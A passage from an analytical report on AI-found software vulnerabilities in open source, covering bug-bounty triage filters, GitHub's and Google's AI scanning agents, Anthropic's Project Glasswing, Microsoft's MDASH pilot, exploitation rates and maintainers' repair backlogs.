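| Illustrative 90% filter | 45 | 5 | 95 | 560 |
| GPT-5 alone | 46 | 4 | 689 | 2,940 |
| Trained RoBERTa | 48 | 2 | 546 | 2,376 |
| GPT-5 with past decisions | 45 | 5 | 137 | 728 |

GPT-5 on its own loses almost as many real flaws as the 90% filter but leaves reviewers with five times as much work. Giving it past decisions closes most of that gap, at least for reports of leaked information. A long-running programme has thousands of past decisions, but a small project may have very few. The models tested are also more than a year behind the best available, and they were given only text, so they couldn't use the screenshots or videos that some reports relied on.

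Kim and colleagues gave their AI judge the results of running the reproducer, and it made no mistakes on 30 valid and 30 invalid reports. That suggests programmes should run the reproducer before asking AI to judge a report, although GPT-6 Sol is also a better model than GPT-5. The test was small, and a judge that wrongly rejects 5% of valid reports would still get all 30 right about one time in five. The researchers also created the invalid reports themselves by attaching wrong explanations to real crashes, and AI agents may make different errors.

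A programme can often choose whether to risk missing more security flaws or handling more false alarms. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Security Bug Report Prediction* (Soltaniani, Razzaq and Ghafari, 2026) tested how well AI models pick out security problems from ordinary bug reports in several datasets. Prompted models found 74% of the security reports, but only 22% of the reports they flagged were about security. Specially trained models found 36%, and 75% of their flags were correct. For every 100 security reports, that means roughly 260 false alarms from the prompted models and 12 from the specially trained ones. The prompted models suit a team that is more worried about missing a flaw, provided it has time to check the false alarms.

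### Wrongful rejection

The five real flaws whose reports the 90% filter rejects remain in the software. Their finders may publish them or give up on the programme, and attackers with similar tools may find them too. Someone else may report the same flaw, but that helps only if the filter accepts the new report. A filter trained on past rejections could treat it as a duplicate of an invalid one.

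One safeguard is to require evidence for rejecting a report as well as for accepting it. Splunk's system may mark a report as a duplicate only if there is evidence that it has the same root cause as another report and affects the same operation. If the evidence is missing or contradictory, the report stays open. This protects honest researchers but leaves more work for human reviewers, because many bad reports are vague and so hard to disprove.

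A programme can also have people audit a sample of the rejected reports. In the example, the filter rejects 860 reports, including the five real flaws. Checking a random tenth of them would take 344 hours and have about a 59% chance of missing all five. Auditors would do better to start with the cases where two AI reviewers disagreed or the claimed damage was greatest. For rejections that AI makes automatically, Czarniak recommends a permanent record of the model version, the test results and the person who approved the outcome. Without this record, an auditor can't tell whether a bad rejection was a one-off or a recurring mistake.

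Appeals can be more efficient than random audits because senders know which reports they believe in. If all five researchers with real flaws appeal, along with a tenth of the other senders, people must review 91 reports. That takes 364 hours, about as long as the random audit, but could recover all five flaws. The total is then 924 hours, still less than a quarter of the original 4,000.

This works only if most people with invalid reports don't appeal, but AI can write an appeal as easily as a report. If everyone appealed, reviewers would again need 4,000 hours. A programme could require new evidence with each appeal or limit appeals per account. Explaining rejections helps honest researchers decide whether to appeal, but it can also help people who send bad reports. Bugcrowd believes that some security firms send it thin reports from several accounts to train their AI systems on the responses.

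HackerOne's staff communicate with researchers and pass critical problems to the customer's security team. They may settle misunderstandings, but HackerOne works for the customer, so it doesn't offer researchers an independent appeal.

Human reviewers make questionable decisions too. Zheng and colleagues found 259 pairs of very similar reports with different outcomes. The researcher with the higher reputation got the better outcome in 60% of the pairs, and the other did in 25%. Researchers with good records may supply better evidence, so the gap doesn't prove favouritism. But a filter trained to match past decisions would copy any favouritism in them, and a high agreement score wouldn't reveal it.

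A dispute over Google's Android bounty shows how hard it can be for outsiders to judge a rejection. In *justafewbugs*, the independent researcher Jesse Li-Yates (2026) describes sending the programme 95 reports within a year, about 95% with a working proof of concept, and receiving $250 in total. Li-Yates compared the closed reports with code that Google later released, and alleges that Google fixed ten of the flaws after closing the reports as duplicates, infeasible or not vulnerabilities. Li-Yates says more than a dozen others are still in the code.

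These are one researcher's allegations about a programme other than the OSS VRP, and they don't show that AI closed the reports. Li-Yates mentions a "rate-limit bot", but that could be a simple script. The account includes Google's side only in quotes from its tickets. In one case Google confirmed a bug and promised a higher reward, then reversed its decision three months later. It later agreed to pay anyway, while maintaining that the report was a duplicate of one "with no security impact".

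Google may have been right to close a report even if it later fixed the bug. Someone else may have reported the bug first, or it may have been harmless and fixed as part of ordinary maintenance. But Li-Yates couldn't see the earlier reports, and says Google admitted giving the wrong reference for one of them. Once a fix is public, a programme could show the second researcher the date of the earlier report and enough of its contents to confirm the match.

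## Using AI to find real flaws in open source code

Much of triage consists of checks the sender could have made before reporting. Some organisations that search open source code with AI make these checks themselves and report only the findings that pass. Their results are the best available evidence that AI can find real flaws in code that other people maintain.

### Checking before disclosure

Both careful teams and bulk senders start by having an AI read the code and propose possible flaws. Bulk senders report these untested, while a careful team first tests each one against the code or a running copy of the software and discards any that fail. A person then reviews the rest before the team contacts the maintainers, usually in private.

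AI can do some of the testing, but it helps to separate testing from proposing possible flaws. GitHub's security agent does the two as separate tasks. In the second, it starts afresh, treats each suggestion as unproven and may well find nothing wrong. Elastic has a second AI assess each report independently for a similar reason. Wang and Zhou (2025), in *Agentic Discovery and Validation of Android App Vulnerabilities*, also divide their system into a discovery phase and a validation phase. They say existing tools for Android apps give analysts thousands of weak warnings and few real flaws.

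GitHub's agent also works out a threat model before it looks for flaws. It records what each part of the program is for, where outside data comes in and what users may normally do. This helps it discard bugs that give an attacker no new abilities.

In Zorz's interview *Too many instructions can hold back AI security audits* (2026), the GitHub researcher Peter Stöckli said that his team validates every report by hand and includes a proof of concept showing the impact. Researchers usually send reports from their own accounts, so that maintainers know whom to ask, and then help write and test the fix. Unlike many people who send AI-generated reports, they can answer follow-up questions. Stöckli said that GitHub tries to deal with false alarms itself rather than leave them to maintainers.

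GitHub and Microsoft took similar care in a pilot of a search system code-named MDASH. According to Wolf and Cochran (2026) in *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes*, the pilot turned thousands of raw findings into 99 checked reports.

### GitHub's agent

In March 2026, GitHub's *How to scan for vulnerabilities* showed how many findings survived each step when the agent searched 40 code repositories, most of them for web applications with many users:

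| Step | Findings left |
|---|---|
| The AI suggested possible flaws | 1,003 |
| The AI examined each suggestion in the code | 139 |
| GitHub merged duplicates from repeated runs | 91 |
| Researchers rejected those they could not reproduce | 71 |
| Researchers rejected those with little impact | 19 |

The agent's own check removed 86% of the suggestions, leaving 91 findings. Only 19 of these (21%) described serious flaws, slightly below the 25% of reports that HackerOne says are valid across its platform. If GitHub had reported all 91, maintainers would have spent 364 hours on them at four hours per report, or about 19 hours per serious flaw. By reporting only the 19, GitHub cut the maintainers' share of the work to 76 hours and did the rest itself.

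The 21% figure is strict, because some of the 52 low-impact findings may have been real vulnerabilities that a project would want to know about. Only 20 of the 91 findings were wrong, and GitHub says it would not call any of those a hallucination. Its researchers could find the code each one described and try the attack, which failed for reasons such as a browser protection or a second access check the AI had overlooked. A human reviewer might also make these mistakes, unlike the made-up function and crash reported to curl in May 2025.

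Like the models that rate incoming reports, the AI had more trouble judging impact. GitHub later added a step to filter out minor flaws. The filter caught about half of them but also marked down a couple of borderline flaws that GitHub had thought worth reporting. At that rate, it would have left researchers about 63 findings to review instead of 91.

GitHub concludes that AI is particularly good at finding errors in a program's logic, such as a missing permission check. The agent flagged 25% of its suggestions about business logic (the rules for what an application should let people do), compared with 13% of those about cross-site scripting. But only 24 suggestions were about business logic, and these rates count what the agent flagged before anyone checked it. The kinds of flaw it flagged most often may not be the kinds it was most often right about.

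The individual cases are more persuasive. The agent found that WooCommerce, which runs online shops, let signed-in customers see guests' orders, including names, addresses and phone numbers. It also found that one type of installation of the chat system Rocket.Chat accepted any password. GitHub's researchers doubted this until they set up their own copy and logged in. They also used a test installation to confirm a flaw in Outline, a document-sharing tool. Outline's developers fixed that flaw and another within three days.

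By March, GitHub had used the agent to report more than 80 vulnerabilities, about 20 of which were already public. GitHub described the agent's success in open source projects but did not say whether all the vulnerabilities were in such projects. It also did not measure how many real flaws the agent missed. That number could be large, since GitHub warns that a second run on the same code can give entirely different results.

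Stöckli put the team's fix rate at 95%. This is stronger evidence of real flaws than GitHub's own tests, because the maintainers decided that their code needed changing. However, maintainers sometimes fix harmless bugs too. Stöckli partly credits the team's clear proofs of concept and help with repairs, so a lone researcher with equally accurate findings might not match that rate.

In September, *How we found 24 Android vulnerabilities* (Stubbings, 2026) presented the results of a version of the agent for mobile apps. One flaw, in the navigation app OsmAnd, could have let another app on the same phone reconstruct the user's routes. *GitHub's AI agent found 24 Android app vulnerabilities* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that another, in Wikipedia's app, could have let an attacker take over an account after the user tapped a single link. Both apps are open source. The AI kept flagging minor flaws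 after Stubbings told it not to, and it sometimes missed a circumstance that made an apparent attack harmless. Pogorelec concludes that every finding still needs a reviewer who knows mobile apps.

It may be hard to find enough such reviewers. In slides presented in 2026, GitHub mentioned more than 800 candidates in its triage pipeline. Reviewing 800 candidates at four hours each would take one person 80 weeks of full-time work.

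### Big Sleep

Project Zero and Google's AI laboratory, DeepMind, developed Big Sleep, an AI agent that searches software for unknown vulnerabilities. Big Sleep had found its first real vulnerability by November 2024, according to Google's *A summer of security*. The flaw was in SQLite, an open source database engine that a huge number of programs use. Google believed this was the first public example of an AI agent finding an unknown, exploitable memory safety flaw in widely used software. ITPro noted that Google limited the claim to memory safety because other AI tools had already found other types of flaws.

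In 2025 Big Sleep found another flaw in SQLite, CVE-2025-6965. Google called it critical and said that only attackers had known about it. If so, this discovery mattered far more than most, because attackers may have been about to use the flaw. But the AI had help, since information from Google's threat intelligence staff had prompted the search. SecurityWeek's *Google Says AI Agent Thwarted Exploitation of Critical Vulnerability* reported that Google refused to explain how it had foiled the attackers. The flaw has a public CVE entry, but outsiders cannot verify the rest of Google's account.

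In August 2025, Google announced the first 20 vulnerabilities reported by its AI agent, Big Sleep. Deccan Chronicle's *Google’s AI Agent ‘Big Sleep’ Flags 20 Vulnerabilities in Open-Source Software* reported that all 20 were in open source code. Ammon News' *Google says its AI-based bug hunter found 20 security vulnerabilities* said at one point that they were "mostly" in open source code, and named the audio and video library FFmpeg and the image editor ImageMagick. Çelebi's (2025) *Google unveils Big Sleep AI for vulnerability detection* reported that Big Sleep detected and reproduced the flaws by itself before a person verified them.

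The flaws were still unfixed when Google announced them, so it withheld their severity and other details. The figure of 20 therefore rested on Google's own verification. It also doesn't include any suspected flaws that Google discarded, so nobody can calculate a false alarm rate like GitHub's from it.

Kotsovinos and Flynn wrote in 2026 that Big Sleep was also helping Google protect its own systems, including Chrome, which has far more people to check and fix its code than most open source projects.

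### Findings in private code

PageBreak found more than 500 flaws, but all were in Google's own web applications, so they are not evidence about open source. They were cross-site scripting flaws, which a machine can confirm comparatively easily by checking whether a harmless test script runs in the browser. A tool that does well at this might do much worse at judging the permission rules of another developer's chat server.

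Mandiant's AI search tool found more than 100 verified, high-severity flaws in two days, according to Help Net Security's *Google’s AI security agents found 100+ critical software vulnerabilities*, but these were in corporate code that Mandiant was examining because someone had stolen it. The tool has produced tens of thousands of findings over ten months. Only the dozens of flaws it found in widely used web extensions and open source projects are comparable with GitHub's results.

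### How serious the flaws are

The number of flaws a tool finds doesn't show how much they matter. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) addresses this with records of vulnerabilities and attacks from January 2025 to August 2026. The group, which tracks attackers for Google, identified flaws that AI had probably discovered and compared them with the rest. Half of them allowed remote code execution, meaning that an attacker could run their own code on the machine from afar, against 26% of the others. Markovic (2026), in *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want*, also reported the group's risk ratings:

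| | Probably found by AI | Others |
|---|---|---|
| Allows remote code execution | 50% | 26% |
| Low risk | 39% | 69% |
| Medium risk | 58% | 28% |
| All other ratings | 3% | 3% |

The last row is the remainder after subtracting the two ratings above it. AI-found flaws were much more likely to be medium risk than low, but apparently no more likely to be high risk. According to Greig (2026), in *Google*, the group rates a flaw as high risk only if it expects attackers to be able to exploit it reliably, usually on a wide scale, and without overcoming any major obstacle. Most of the AI-found flaws that allowed remote code execution must not have met that standard, so Markovic's headline is stronger than the ratings support.

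The researchers gave two reasons for caution. One is that people choose where to point the AI, and research programmes tend to aim it at infrastructure and at the boundaries that protect sensitive privileges, where any flaw is likely to be serious. This could explain the entire gap. Suppose that 60% of flaws in infrastructure and 10% of flaws elsewhere allow remote code execution, whoever finds them. If AI research programmes find 80% of their flaws in infrastructure, half of all their flaws will allow remote code execution. If other researchers find 32% of theirs in infrastructure, only 26% of all their flaws will. AI would then be no better than people at finding serious flaws in any given program.

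Someone who runs an AI tool on whatever code a bounty covers, without choosing targets this way, shouldn't expect half of the real flaws it finds to allow remote code execution.

The other reason is that public records undercount AI discoveries. CVE entries have no standard label for them, and providers of online services often fix flaws that AI has found without requesting an entry. The comparison group therefore includes some AI discoveries. If they resemble the ones that the researchers identified, the true gap is wider than 24 percentage points. But people may be more likely to credit AI when it finds something serious, in which case the unlabelled discoveries are less serious and the true gap is narrower. The records don't show which is the case.

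### How often attackers use them

Attackers may never exploit a flaw, even a serious one. In *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, a report for the security company VulnCheck, Garrity (2026) examined actual attacks. He combined his own list of flaws credited to Anthropic, including those from its Project Glasswing, with a list of AI discoveries from a research initiative at Berkeley. Attackers had exploited 14 of the 1,061 vulnerabilities on the two lists, or 1.3%, compared with an overall rate of about 1.4% for the first half of 2026.

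Several of the 14 affect open source software. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) lists the Linux kernel, the publishing system Ghost and the file server ProFTPD among the affected products, along with commercial ones such as Microsoft Windows.

Garrity concluded that AI-found flaws were not inherently more likely to attract attackers. This doesn't contradict Google's study, which measured what an attacker could do with a flaw, because VulnCheck counted flaws that attackers had exploited. But with only 14 cases, the true exploitation rate for AI-found flaws could plausibly be from 0.7% to 2.2%, so the evidence that they are exploited at the same rate as other flaws is weaker than it looks.

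The two rates also measure slightly different things. The 1.3% is the share of the AI-found flaws that attackers exploited. For the 1.4%, VulnCheck took all the flaws it newly identified as exploited over six months, some of them years old, and divided their number by the number of CVEs published in the same period. Judging by its breakdown, about 30% of those exploited flaws had been public for more than a year. Without them, the overall rate would be about 1%, and the AI-found flaws would appear slightly more likely to be exploited, though a difference that small could easily be chance.

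The figures may also change with time. Half of the exploited flaws in VulnCheck's catalogue were added 80 days or more after publication. CyberScoop's *AI-assisted security tools are finding more bugs* (2026) pointed out that the major AI search programmes began only in April and May. If a flaw became public in late May, barely five weeks remained in the half-year for attackers to exploit it and researchers to notice.

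Google's group found that attackers had used only 0.23% of all vulnerabilities disclosed in 2026, or about one in 431, a much lower rate than VulnCheck's 1.3% for AI-found flaws. But the two organisations keep separate records of attacks, and VulnCheck's contain far more. VulnCheck logged 495 exploited flaws in six months, while Google's group recorded 141 in eight. The difference between the rates therefore doesn't show that AI-found flaws are five or six times as dangerous.

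Attackers can exploit an AI-found flaw quickly when they want to. An AI agent from Hacktron discovered one in BeyondTrust's commercial remote access software. Google's researchers saw one group of attackers exploit it within four days of its disclosure and five more within a week, according to Mascellino (2026), in *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says*. The researchers described confirmed attacks of this kind as an early indicator and not yet a trend.

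There are more flaws to fix than there used to be. Monthly disclosures rose from 5,045 in January to 10,740 in August. Greig reported that the year's total had passed 67,000 by late September, already above the roughly 66,000 that FIRST expected for all of 2026. Microsoft fixed a record 622 flaws in its July update and credited AI for the surge, according to The Next Web's *AI is finding twice as many software flaws. Almost none get exploited* (2026). Not all of the growth comes from AI, though, and The Next Web attributes much of the record volume to companies finding flaws in their own products rather than to reports from outsiders. Google, for example, found most of the flaws in a recent Chrome update itself.

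### Why neither study measures the valid share

Both studies start from published vulnerabilities. A vulnerability is normally published only after somebody accepts that the flaw is real, so the data contain almost none of the invalid reports that Google and curl complained about.

Suppose one AI tool generates 1,000 reports and another generates 40, and each batch contains 20 real flaws. Both tools add 20 entries to the CVE catalogue. Ten of the real flaws in each batch might allow remote code execution, and attackers might use none of them. The two tools would look identical in either study, although 2% of the first tool's reports are valid, compared with 50% of the second's. At four hours per report, recipients would spend 200 hours per real flaw with the first tool and eight with the second.

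Google's figure therefore doesn't prove that half of AI-generated reports describe serious flaws, nor does VulnCheck's prove that almost 99% of them are worthless. Most vulnerabilities are never exploited, whoever finds them, and a report has succeeded if the maintainers fix the flaw before anyone exploits it.

The people who used AI to find the flaws in these studies probably also differ from the people who flood bounty programs with reports. VulnCheck's list relies partly on discoveries credited to Anthropic, which has the staff to check its findings. Someone who sends hundreds of unchecked reports contributes few CVEs, and may not mention AI when a report turns out to be right.

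To measure what share of AI-assisted reports are valid, researchers would have to follow every such report sent to a group of projects, including those rejected, and record what the maintainers decided. Curl's records come closest to this. In April, when nearly all of its reports involved AI, about 15% were valid. That is compatible with GitHub's 95% fix rate, because GitHub's figure covers only reports its researchers had already checked, while curl counted every report it received.

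## Getting accurate findings repaired

GitHub's researchers help repair the flaws they report, but most people who report flaws don't. Maintainers have to confirm the flaw, write a fix that doesn't break anything else, test and release it, and then users have to install it.

A project can fall behind on this work even if every report it receives is valid. Suppose its maintainers have 60 hours a month for security, and each flaw takes four hours to confirm and six to repair. They can deal with six flaws a month. If ten arrive each month, the backlog grows by four a month and reaches 48 after a year.

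*How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era* (Poireault, 2026) reports that OpenSSL's inbox now gets roughly 70 reports and enquiries a month, up from about nine. Robinson, of the Open Source Security Foundation, told Poireault that since spring maintainers had been struggling with relevant findings as well as poor ones. Companies have the same trouble. Quincy Castro, head of information security at the software company Chainguard, said banks were using AI to find vulnerabilities they were "not equipped to fix".

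### The MDASH pilot

GitHub and its parent company, Microsoft, tried to reduce how much maintainers had to read and give them more help with repairs. Their MDASH pilot covered six open source projects: AutoGPT, Caddy, Express, FastMCP, ImageMagick and Netty. All six had received money from a GitHub security fund, and people download the related software more than 20 billion times a month, according to *開源維護者苦於抓漏 微軟攜手 GitHub 推修復建議試驗* (2026), from the Taiwanese news service 商傳媒.

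An initial scan by Microsoft's MAI Cyber model produced thousands of raw findings. GitHub Security Lab removed duplicates, and seven researchers from Microsoft's FORGE Lab then checked findings by hand. They developed a specific repair for each confirmed flaw before anyone contacted the maintainers. According to Wolf and Cochran, this process led to 99 private reports, or about 16 per project.

By 15 November the maintainers had fixed 55 of the 99 flaws, but only 14 of the fixes had reached an official release, so people who install only official releases were still exposed to the other 85 flaws. These figures are early, and maintainers would have had almost no time to fix and release anything reported in the final week.

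An ImageMagick maintainer said that just reading and understanding a security report used to take 30 minutes to an hour, and that reports with checked suggestions were much quicker to handle. Even if the pilot saved a full hour on each of the 99 reports, the total would be only 99 hours across six projects. The maintainers probably saved more time on the findings they never saw, since 2,000 raw findings at half an hour each would have taken them 1,000 hours.

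The pilot added repair capacity, because Microsoft's researchers did work that the maintainers would otherwise have done, but it didn't remove the shortage. A Netty maintainer said that finding flaws was no longer the bottleneck and that repairs depended entirely on the maintainers' limited time. The approach is also hard to extend. The researchers spent about two days per project on manual checks, and at that pace the same team would need more than five years to cover the 680 open source projects to which Anthropic has reported flaws.

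### Project Glasswing

In April 2026, Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gave about 50 partners access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model not released to the public, to find flaws in their own software. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the company also used the model to scan more than 1,000 open source projects. *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* (Poireault, 2026) notes that by July, VulnCheck had found only 126 published CVEs, compared with more than 23,000 reported findings, or about one for every 180.

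One might conclude that nearly all the findings were false. But the 23,000 were candidates, meaning every distinct crash or suspected flaw that the AI had produced before anyone checked it. Maintainers had heard about only a small fraction of them. The table combines the May figures in Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, and in Anthropic's update with the November figures from Anthropic (2026):

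| | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
| Reported, no known patch | 1,499 | 4,458 |

VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) reports that the company's count of CVEs had also risen, to 442. That is still only about one for every 86 candidates.

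Invalid findings account for some of the gap. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 candidates for Anthropic and confirmed 6,009 of them, or 94%. This measure is generous, since according to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) it includes duplicates and real bugs that the maintainers won't fix, perhaps because no attacker can reach them. Curl applied a stricter test to the 45 findings it received in November and confirmed five vulnerabilities, or 11%. Even at that rate, the full set of candidates would include about 4,200 vulnerabilities, nearly ten times the number of CVEs that VulnCheck found.

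The largest drop-off occurs before maintainers hear of a flaw. In November, 87% of the candidate flaws had not reached a maintainer. Anthropic says human review limits its pace, so most of the candidates were waiting for someone to check them.

Repairs are slow too. Between May and November, the number of reports without a known patch tripled. Anthropic learned of 532 more patches in that time, roughly 100 a month. At that rate, maintainers would need almost four years to clear the remaining 4,458 reports, even if Anthropic sent no more. The real backlog is smaller, because Anthropic sent nearly two-thirds of its reports without outside review and some of those will be false alarms.

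In May, Anthropic partly attributed the low number of patches to timing, since most of the 90 days it allows maintainers had not yet passed. That explanation is weaker now, because even if all 629 patches were for the 1,596 flaws reported by 22 May, 967 of those flaws would still have had no known patch more than five months later. Some of the 967 may have been duplicates or reports that Anthropic has since withdrawn, but probably not all.

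CVE counts also miss some repairs. By November, Anthropic's findings had led to 230 CVEs and 503 GitHub Security Advisories, which are notices that a project can publish with or without a CVE. Some maintainers release a fix without any notice, and Anthropic has to search for the patch, so the 629 known patches may be an undercount.

The low CVE count is thus weak evidence that Claude's findings were false. The count is low mainly because people had checked and reported few of the findings, and to a lesser extent because repairs were slow.

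### A dispute over the number of fixes

VulnCheck is much more critical. It reported that Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 findings since September but only 15 fixes, for a total of 217. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, repeated the total and said Anthropic had not responded to a request for comment.

The 217 comes from Anthropic's public ledger, which lists individual findings. Anthropic's dashboard, which gives overall totals, showed 629 patched flaws, up 208 over about the same period from the 421 that Garrity (2026) recorded in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*. Anthropic withholds a finding's details until its disclosure window closes, so the ledger may show fixes later than the dashboard does. VulnCheck's count of 442 CVEs also suggests that 217 is too low. Garrity had noticed the mismatch in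 September and suspected that nobody was reviewing the ledger properly.

Outsiders can't settle this while most of the details remain secret. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (2026) objected in June that Anthropic was asking people to trust it, and called it strange that almost none of the flaws had been patched. Both sides also have a commercial interest, since Anthropic sells the models and VulnCheck sells information about which vulnerabilities matter.

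VulnCheck's criticism is stronger on duplicates. The ledger listed two in September and more than 1,650 in November. Anthropic says this is because many of its findings turned out to describe the same bug. Garrity also found 18 flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them. The longer a finding waits for review, the more likely it is that someone else will fix the flaw first.

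Claude's severity ratings were also much higher than the maintainers'. Of the findings both had rated, Claude rated 91.5% as critical or high, and the maintainers 51.3%.

### Who does the repairs

Organisations that repair their own code have fixed AI-found vulnerabilities much faster. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in a single version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview. Companies using Anthropic's Claude Security tool patched more than 2,100 in the three weeks after its launch, while Anthropic knew of 97 patches in open source projects at that time. Anthropic says the companies were faster because they were fixing their own code, whereas open source repairs usually depend on volunteers and a private disclosure process.

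Some volunteers asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time to design patches. Anthropic put the average time to patch a serious flaw at two weeks, but it gave that figure only about six weeks after Glasswing's launch, so the average couldn't have included a repair that would take six months.

In October, Anthropic began offering OSS Scanner, a service that sends unreviewed findings straight to projects that ask for them. This speeds up reporting but leaves the maintainers to check the findings (Pogorelec, 2026, *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers*). In a test of an early version, security testers examined 97 findings rated high or critical. They judged 85 fit to disclose, 11 real but duplicates, and one invalid.

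Whether OSS Scanner helps depends on the project. Anton Arapov of OpenSSL Corporation said a report with a real exploit attached is "basically job done for an engineer", because the engineer can verify it immediately. Reviewing curl's 45 findings at four hours each would take 180 hours, or 36 hours for each of the five confirmed vulnerabilities.

Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* (2026) acknowledges that many projects are already overwhelmed and says the service is for those that can keep up with verified reports of serious flaws. Projects can also pause the reports, and unreviewed findings carry no 90-day deadline. The service therefore removes Anthropic's bottleneck by using maintainers' time, but only with their consent.

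### The Linux kernel

Microsoft also used MDASH on the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. *Lessons from 59 Linux Kernel Bug Reports* (Zhang, 2026) lists 59 reports, 38 merged fixes and 33 CVEs. The researchers demonstrated eight ways for someone with an ordinary account to gain full control of a machine, so at least some of the flaws were serious. Fixes outnumbered CVEs by five, which is another reason not to measure repairs by counting CVEs.

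These reports fared better than most. Trail of Bits, a security company, keeps a public tally of an initiative that uses AI to find and fix flaws in 70 open source codebases:

| Source of the reports | Reports | Merged or known fixes | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| MDASH, Linux kernel | 59 | 38 | 64% |
| MDASH, six projects | 99 | 55 | 56% |
| Trail of Bits | 2,036 | 466 | 23% |
| Anthropic | 5,087 | 629 | 12% |

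The fix rates are not a ranking of the tools, because the reports differ in age and in how carefully people checked them, and Trail of Bits' figure includes reports that maintainers closed during triage. Still, the two small batches, which Microsoft's researchers investigated before reporting, have much higher fix rates than the two large ones.

The kernel's maintainers also had to handle everyone else's reports, including the many duplicates Torvalds had complained about. *AI Bug Reports Are Drowning Open Source*, a blog post, describes two responses. The project moved reports to a public channel, where people can check whether someone has already reported a flaw. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior kernel developer, uses AI but submits fixes instead of just reports. The public channel reduces duplicate work without adding anyone to do repairs, while a developer who knows the code well enough to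 write a good fix adds repair capacity.

### GrapheneOS's claim about Android

Android phones use the Linux kernel, and Google has its own queue of fixes for the rest of the system. When GrapheneOS claimed in October that AI-found flaws had overwhelmed Google, it was referring partly to backporting, which means adapting those fixes to older versions of Android. If Google supports four versions and a flaw affects all of them, one discovery can require four patches, each with its own tests.

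In September, before the bounty pause, GrapheneOS complained about delays. It said Google's update for its own Pixel phones included fixes to standard Android code that other manufacturers had not received, even in the private previews they use to prepare updates. Rudra (2026) says in *GrapheneOS Isn't Happy With Google Over Pixel's Widening Head Start* that those manufacturers might have to wait until December.

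The two complaints suggest different causes. In September, GrapheneOS accused Google of "gatekeeping" the patches, which implies a choice, while in October it blamed the volume of AI discoveries. Both could be true, but a delay caused by company policy is not evidence of overload. Neither Rudra's article nor *Google praised AI for finding bugs* (Keverenge, 2026) includes a reply from Google. Testing the overload claim would require knowing how long Google took to distribute Android fixes before and after the rise in AI discoveries.

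### Why delay matters more when attackers use AI

Private reporting usually relies on an embargo, an agreement to keep a flaw secret until a fix is ready. The computer scientist Anil Madhavapeddy argues that AI agents can turn public clues about a flaw into a working attack, which makes embargoes less effective. He concludes that projects need to patch and release faster, according to InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026).

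A fix that a project merges in public gives attackers a clue to the flaw. Suppose users get the new version 20 days after the fix appears. If an attacker needs 30 days to work out the flaw from the fix, users who update promptly are safe. If AI cuts those 30 days to two, those users are exposed for 18 days. In the MDASH pilot, 41 flaws had a fix but no official release containing it. Any of those fixes that were already public would have given attackers such a clue.

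An embargo also depends on nobody else finding the flaw in the meantime. The duplicate reports on the kernel's mailing list make that doubtful. VulnCheck also describes a case in which the AI security company Aisle found an OpenSSL flaw and supplied a fix well before Anthropic reported the same flaw. If two companies can find a flaw independently, an attacker with a similar tool may find it too, and a long repair queue gives the attacker more time.

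The evidence that attackers are getting faster is mixed. In VulnCheck's data, the median time between a flaw's publication and its known exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 in the first half of 2026. But over the same period, the share of exploited flaws that attackers had used by the day of publication also fell, from 29% to 23%. That share would probably have risen if AI were already defeating embargoes on a large scale. Madhavapeddy's argument is therefore more useful as a reason to prepare than as a description of what has happened so far.

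Faster releases help only people who install them. OpenSSF's *The AI Security Gap Hiding in Software Maintenance* (2026) reports results from a Linux Foundation survey of 308 people who work on security. It was written by the head of ActiveState, a software company that co-sponsored the research. Respondents' most common reason for postponing a fix was the risk of breaking something (28%), followed by lack of time (22%). While 83% worried about the maintenance caused by frequent updates, only 44% felt prepared for it. More frequent releases could make users fall further behind, particularly when an application contains many open source components that each need updating.

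### Patches written by AI

An AI-written patch saves time only if reviewing it takes less work than writing one. The project with 60 hours a month can handle six flaws, since each takes four hours to confirm and six to repair. Suppose reviewing an AI-written patch takes two hours, and a good patch completes the repair. If every patch is good, the maintainers can handle ten flaws a month. If half are bad and the maintainers have to redo those repairs themselves, they can handle fewer than seven. If fewer than a third are good, the patches take more time than they save.

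Google's CodeMender, an AI agent that repairs vulnerabilities, contributed 72 security fixes between April and October 2025 to open source projects of up to 4.5 million lines of code. The figure is Google's, as reported in *AI is adding to the review load on open-source projects* (Zorz, 2026), which covers a paper written by six authors for a computing society's policy council. The paper points out that maintainers still have to judge what AI produces. The 72 fixes added repair capacity, but it isn't clear how many other patches maintainers rejected or how long they spent on reviews. The fixes also averaged only about a dozen a month, and today's agents may do considerably better.

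A less careful set-up can create a lot of work. In *The Maintainer's Dilemma*, a developer describes leaving Google's coding agent Jules running on two projects during a cruise and coming home to more than 120 proposed changes. Only about five were distinct, because the agent had resubmitted the same changes each day when nobody merged the earlier ones. The agent had found real problems, but none of its solutions was quite right. A limit like curl's, of two open proposals per contributor, would have prevented most of these submissions.

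Even good patches can wait a long time for a reviewer. Trail of Bits counted 466 fixes that maintainers had merged and 213 that were still open. Merged fixes also need upkeep, and GitHub's *Welcome to the Eternal September of open source* (2026) argues that the contributor may get the credit while the maintainer is left with that work.

Stenberg says AI reports rarely contain fixes, but writing the fix isn't the slow part at curl. His team would save more time with a reliable way to tell vulnerabilities from ordinary bugs than with AI-written patches. Those patches would be more useful to the maintainers who told Anthropic they needed time to design fixes.

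### Money for maintainers

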